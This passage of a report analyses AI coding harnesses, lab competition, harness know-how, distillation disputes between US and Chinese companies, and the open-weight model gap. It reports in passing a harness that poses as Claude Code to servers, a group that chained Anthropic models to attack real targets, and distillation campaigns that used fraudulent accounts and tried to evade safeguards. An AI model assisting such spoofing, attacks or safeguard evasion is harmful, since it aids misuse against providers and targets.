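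Neither explanation fully fits the labs' behavior. Anthropic also has matching models, yet it keeps Claude Code closed and tried hard to remove the copies. Google moved from an open harness to a closed one. The labs may have reasons unrelated to know-how, such as hiding future plans or controlling how people use cheap subscriptions. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi, an independent harness, identifies itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code so customers can use their Claude subscriptions with it.

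Labs do, however, use access to their models against competitors, which supports the second explanation. According to IDC (2026), Anthropic restricted the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf. On August 28, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI feared SpaceX would break its terms of service, as Musk's companies had done before. OpenAI also withheld future models from Cursor, starting with GPT-6 Astra.

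The threat had limited force. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who became a SpaceX executive, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*, 2026). Anthropic, which had agreed to buy about $45 billion of computing from SpaceX, did not follow OpenAI's example. OpenAI let the November deadline pass, and on December 2, two days after SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to keep OpenAI's models in the product, including Astra. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained the reversal and that the new safeguards on how SpaceX may use the models are vague.

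### What outsiders have learned to do

In published comparisons, good independent harnesses often come within a few points of the labs' own, which suggests that having the matching model is not the only thing that counts. In April, Barbaste and colleagues concluded that a harness for many models must settle for features that all the models share. By July they had changed their minds, having found that Hermes, Pi and OpenCode use each developer's special features for caching and reasoning, though this requires writing and maintaining separate code for each developer. OpenCode, for example, has nine base prompts for different families of models and gives GPT models a patch tool for editing.

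So outsiders can learn most of the skill, but according to Barbaste and colleagues, they can't retune their harness from the model's own servers on the day of its release. The researchers did not measure how many more tasks an independent harness fails as a result, or how long the disadvantage lasts.

Cursor's success is weaker evidence of what outsiders can do alone. Truell says Cursor was one of OpenAI's first users and worked closely with its team for years, and OpenAI describes nearly four years of joint work. Cursor also got new models before their public release, and OpenAI helped it adapt its tools to the Codex models. Some of Cursor's know-how therefore came from the labs, and a newcomer couldn't count on the same treatment.

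Pi and mini-SWE-agent are better examples. A small team built Pi around a minimal core, and researchers at Princeton and Stanford wrote mini-SWE-agent's 100-line loop. Without Cursor's commercial resources, both have come close to or beaten the labs' harnesses in some tests, though results depend on the model and the task.

An outsider can also make a matching model instead of waiting for one. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor, before it joined SpaceX, trained its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Training a model this way requires far more money and computing power than writing a harness, but no permission from a lab.

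## How easily does it pass between countries?

Know-how already moves between the United States and China in both directions. Alibaba built Qwen Code from a Google harness, and Cursor trained one of its own models from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But a country that stole the weights of a leading foreign model, or trained one just as good, might still lack the skill to build and tune a harness for it, and so get much less out of it than the original developer does.

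### Weights without the know-how

Andrew Lohn, who leads a team studying AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission on April 30, 2026, that China may want to steal model weights, chips, and "the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training" (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He also gave an example from chipmaking of know-how that stolen designs don't include. Someone with the designs for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on computer chips, would still struggle to build it, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads.

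The tacit knowledge on Lohn's list was for training models, not building harnesses. The lithography example was about a machine whose copy may not run just like the original, whereas a copied harness does. Lohn used that example to argue that companies' know-how is becoming easier to steal. As companies put agents to work, they turn what their staff know into digital files, which a thief can copy. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did this when it moved its rules and decisions into a repository for Codex.

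Lohn's testimony also describes a Chinese group that linked about twenty AI models, gave them different jobs, and used them to attack real targets. The models came from Anthropic, which had not helped the group. Lohn said the attack techniques were old and unsophisticated, and that the advantage came from trying many of them. The case shows that a Chinese group could organize American models into a working system, but it doesn't show that the group got the most out of them.

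A thief who has the weights can also retrain the model for a different harness, which a paying customer can't do. In the Polar experiment, training raised a small Qwen model's score in Codex from 3.8% to 26.4%. Retraining a leading model would take far more computing power, but the method would be much the same.

The thief would probably be slower to learn the model's quirks, especially if the developer had never released it, because there would be no public advice to draw on. When Lohn testified, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from general use, and he pointed out that China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Cursor spends weeks tuning its harness for each new model, even with early access and sometimes the developer's help. A team without that help might need longer, but probably not years.

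Chips could be a bigger obstacle than the harness. Anyone can download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, but most people who do can't run them. The main file is about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a report by the software nonprofit Mozilla, describes a setup for running the model with 64 or more AI chips.

### Is it worse to lose the model or the harness?

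Gundlach and colleagues argue that a harness may need as much protection as a model's weights, depending on how closely the two fit each other. If a developer has tuned them together, a thief needs both to get the full performance, so stealing only one does less damage. If the harness works well with any model, one theft could improve many models with little adaptation.

One proposal is for companies to make a stolen harness less useful by having it rely on services that only the lab or its customers can reach. For example, OpenAI already runs Codex's compaction service on its own servers.

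The office tasks in *PolyWorkBench* suggest how much each theft might help. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.805 in Hermes, its best harness other than Claude Code, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 0.887 in Codex. On these tasks, someone who stole Opus 4.8 and ran it in Hermes would therefore do worse than someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 and Codex for free and used them together. Stealing Claude Code wouldn't help the GLM-5.2 user either, because GLM-5.2 scored only 0.855 in it.

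On other tasks, stolen weights would be nearly as useful without the lab's own harness. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on software repairs was only about 2 points lower in two neutral harnesses than in Claude Code.

A single harness can help models from several families. The one that AHE produced by automated search raised the scores of three other model families by 5 to 10 points on Terminal-Bench 2. But the search took only 32 hours, so a well-funded rival could repeat it instead of stealing the result. The Claude Code leak also didn't visibly help a distant rival catch up. This evidence suggests that weights are the more valuable target, and that Gundlach and colleagues probably overstate the danger of losing a harness alone.

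### How distillation can carry harness skill

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model and trains its own model on the replies, so it doesn't need to steal any files. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four uses for the stronger model: writing training data, revealing its reasoning, cleaning existing data, and grading another model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately, with their own models or with permission. The paper calls distillation "adversarial" when it is large-scale, unauthorized, and benefits a foreign adversary.

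For an agent, the training material is a transcript of a whole task. The developer runs the strong model in a harness on many programming problems, keeps the transcripts of successful attempts, and trains its own model to produce each of the strong model's outputs, given the transcript up to that point.

The student model can learn from these transcripts when to search, when to run a test, how to recover from a failed edit and when to stop, as well as how to program. Builders often use a harness to enforce such habits. LangChain, for example, made its harness remind the agent to verify its work before finishing. If the student learns to do this without a reminder, its developer no longer needs that part of the harness.

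Transcripts of Claude running in Claude Code include Anthropic's instructions and tool descriptions, but transcripts of Claude running in a developer's own harness include only that developer's. Neither kind records the designs that failed or the tests that led to the final design, so transcripts are more useful for imitating an agent than for learning to tune a harness.

A student model trained on transcripts may do much worse in other harnesses, and the small model that Gai and colleagues trained this way recovered only part of its harness's benefit.

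One Chinese project used distillation to train a model for a job that harnesses often do. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, describes a paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to do the coordinating.

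### The accusations and China's replies

In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, say the exchanges targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, the abilities a model needs in a harness. According to Just Security, Moonshot concentrated on agentic reasoning and tool use, while DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers. MiniMax, which was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, sought agentic coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

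The White House made its own accusation on April 23, in a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China, to distill American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that it also described proxy accounts and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander", according to Lawfare.

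In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba, in a letter to a Senate committee. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) gives the figures as nearly 29 million exchanges and about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm promises.

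On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a more detailed advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The agencies described which models each company had distilled and why. CyberScoop reports that one company had sent millions of queries to improve abilities that included agentic reasoning and coding. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies considered distillation a core part of several companies' strategies and said it had narrowed the gap with American models.

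China's commerce ministry called these claims groundless the next day. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that distillation is "a common practice", including in the United States, and that the accusations reflected American "anxiety and double standards". The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the dispute has let Washington extend its domestic policy agenda into its diplomacy.

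The denials don't seriously weaken the evidence that large-scale collection took place. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into industry. In one published project, researchers used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in training a Qwen model. But using answers from American models in research is different from running thousands of fraudulent accounts, and much of the evidence for the accounts comes from companies that compete with those they accuse.

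### How much does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with about 6.4 billion tokens in the set of worked examples used to train DeepSeek-R1. Divided equally among the three companies, the exchanges would give each one 8 to 21 times as much text as that set. This is roughly one order of magnitude, though CNAS says the difference is several. An equal split is also misleading, because MiniMax had about four-fifths of the exchanges.

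Volume doesn't show how much the models improved, though. CNAS explains that measuring the effect would mean training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled text, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. It argues that the companies would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation weren't worthwhile. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, doubts that this is much evidence of the size of the benefit, because Moonshot would distill even if it helped only a little. He thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was far from the only reason for its performance. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the companies involved, also acknowledge that the size of the effect is disputed.

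Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates, from experiments with smaller models, that distillation may let a company reach similar performance with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. It adds that distillation is unlikely to replace reinforcement learning. A company still needs training environments for reinforcement learning, and CNAS describes the Chinese industry that supplies them as relatively undeveloped.

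None of these estimates separates skill at working in a harness from other abilities. There is weak evidence that GLM's agent skills did not come mainly from transcripts made in Claude Code. If they had, GLM should do best in that harness, but GLM-5.2 scored higher in Codex on the office tasks, and GLM-5.1's scores were nearly the same in all four harnesses.

### Harnesses from both countries

Chinese companies make their own harnesses, including Alibaba's Qwen Code, Moonshot's Kimi Code and one from DeepSeek. In the Polar experiment, Alibaba's small Qwen model did better in Qwen Code than in the American harnesses Claude Code and Codex, even before its extra training.

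Other results are less favorable to Alibaba and DeepSeek. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code with the same model and found no clear improvement. Nobody has published the same test for Claude Code, so this can't show that Alibaba is worse at tuning than Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra solved fewer tasks in DeepSeek's harness than in PI and cost more than four times as much, but DeepSeek had little reason to tune its harness for an OpenAI model.

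Chinese models also do well in harnesses from outside China. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 beat Inkling, an American open-weight model, in all three harnesses tested. Mozilla's report cites a version of Terminal-Bench in which every model ran in the same harness. There, GLM-5.2 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.7 and trailed Opus 4.8 by about four points, at less than a fifth of the cost per test.

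Hacktron, a security company, got a similar result when it used its own harness to test which known bugs eight models could find in a web application. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, reports that the open-weight models trailed the best closed ones only narrowly. Hacktron sells the harness, and the test covered one small application with 15 patched bugs.

A country without good harness builders could still download a competent harness. It couldn't count on getting the newest ones, since companies can stop sharing, as Google did with Gemini CLI. It would also need people who could adapt the harness to its own models, but Chinese developers already do similar work, such as training the coding model KAT-Coder in several harnesses.

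Harness know-how has also moved from China to the United States. Manus, an agent company founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, moved its base to Singapore in 2025. Its agent ran on models from other companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba, so the harness was a large part of what Manus itself had built. Meta announced in late December 2025 that it was buying the company, and in 2026 the Chinese government ordered the deal undone.

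The order suggests that Chinese officials thought an agent company was worth keeping even though it had no leading model. They may also have wanted to discourage other founders from moving abroad, or to gain leverage in disputes with Washington. Meta was also buying users and revenue, so its interest doesn't show how much it valued the harness. Engineers keep what they learned from one another even if a purchase is undone and the shares and code are returned.

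### What the open-weight gap can show

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, so the gap between the two groups gives an indirect test. If harness skill mattered a lot and China lacked it, Chinese models should be far behind, especially on long agent tasks.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months overall. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finds the first public closed model to reach it. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. The measured lag grows by a day each day and falls when a better open-weight model comes out. None had by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

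The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model in this area, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had looked at short and long tasks separately in July. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. One longer test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which an expert would need about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a newer Claude model until step 11 and then stalled.

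This pattern is consistent with Chinese models lacking something that long tasks require. But AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it didn't know enough about cybersecurity or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI also treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

The pattern doesn't appear everywhere, either. METR's time horizons also measure how well agents handle long tasks, and Mozilla, which advocates for open models, calculates from METR's data that these models are about 4.4 months behind on that measure. That is closer to the overall gap than to the gap in cybersecurity.

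A more basic problem with all these comparisons is that running every model in the same harness reveals almost nothing about how good Chinese companies are at building harnesses. A company's skill at building them would change the measured gap only if it had also shaped how the company trained its model. The results also depend on the tester's skill. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

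There are also gaps between companies in the same country. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the closed leaders when its weights came out on December 1, much further than Kimi K3.1 Pro had been at its release. Amazon has plenty of chips and can hire American engineers, so a general lack of American know-how can't explain its lag. These figures also exclude the models that Chinese companies keep closed.

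The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Raschka also points out that labs may have had models with these scores before releasing them. Three months is therefore probably too low an estimate of the gap between what American and Chinese labs can do.

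### Computing power, access and language

Differences in computing power could explain much of the gap, even if harness skill were equal. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models) combined. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so having less limits how many ideas they can try as well as how large a model they can train. Copying a rival's methods helps, but a company that learned them on the day of a release might still need three months to train a model with them, while the rival keeps improving. Epoch AI concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the top.

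A shortage of chips also makes it harder to tune a harness, because a company that can run fewer tests will miss more small improvements. An outsider might then wrongly blame the weaker harness on a lack of skill.

Mowshowitz's assessment of Kimi K3 is some evidence that agent skills are not China's main weakness. In July he judged the model to be about six months behind the leaders, and closer to them in post-training than in pre-training, the first and broadest stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Developers teach a model to use tools and work in a harness mostly in post-training, so if Chinese labs lacked harness skill, we would expect the larger gap to be there. However, this is one writer's early impression of one model.

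Limited access to American models is a more likely reason for Chinese builders to fall behind in making harnesses for those models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a harness company there can't openly test its product with Claude or get new versions early, as Cursor does. But the restrictions have gaps. The Atlantic Council cites a report that OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which current export rules allow. Missing early access to Claude matters much less for a company building a harness around Qwen or Kimi.

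Chinese companies may also be aiming for low prices more than top performance. Lohn argues that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for many uses. Prices fit this account. One run of AISI's long cyber tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that competes on price has less reason to spend on the last few points of performance, whether from the model or the harness.

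Language probably explains little. Tests written mainly in English could put Chinese models at a disadvantage, and instructions tuned in one language may not work as well in another. But on *PolyWorkBench*, whose tasks used documents in ten languages, the Chinese model GLM-5.2's best score was higher than GPT-5.5's and only 0.036 below Claude Opus 4.8's.
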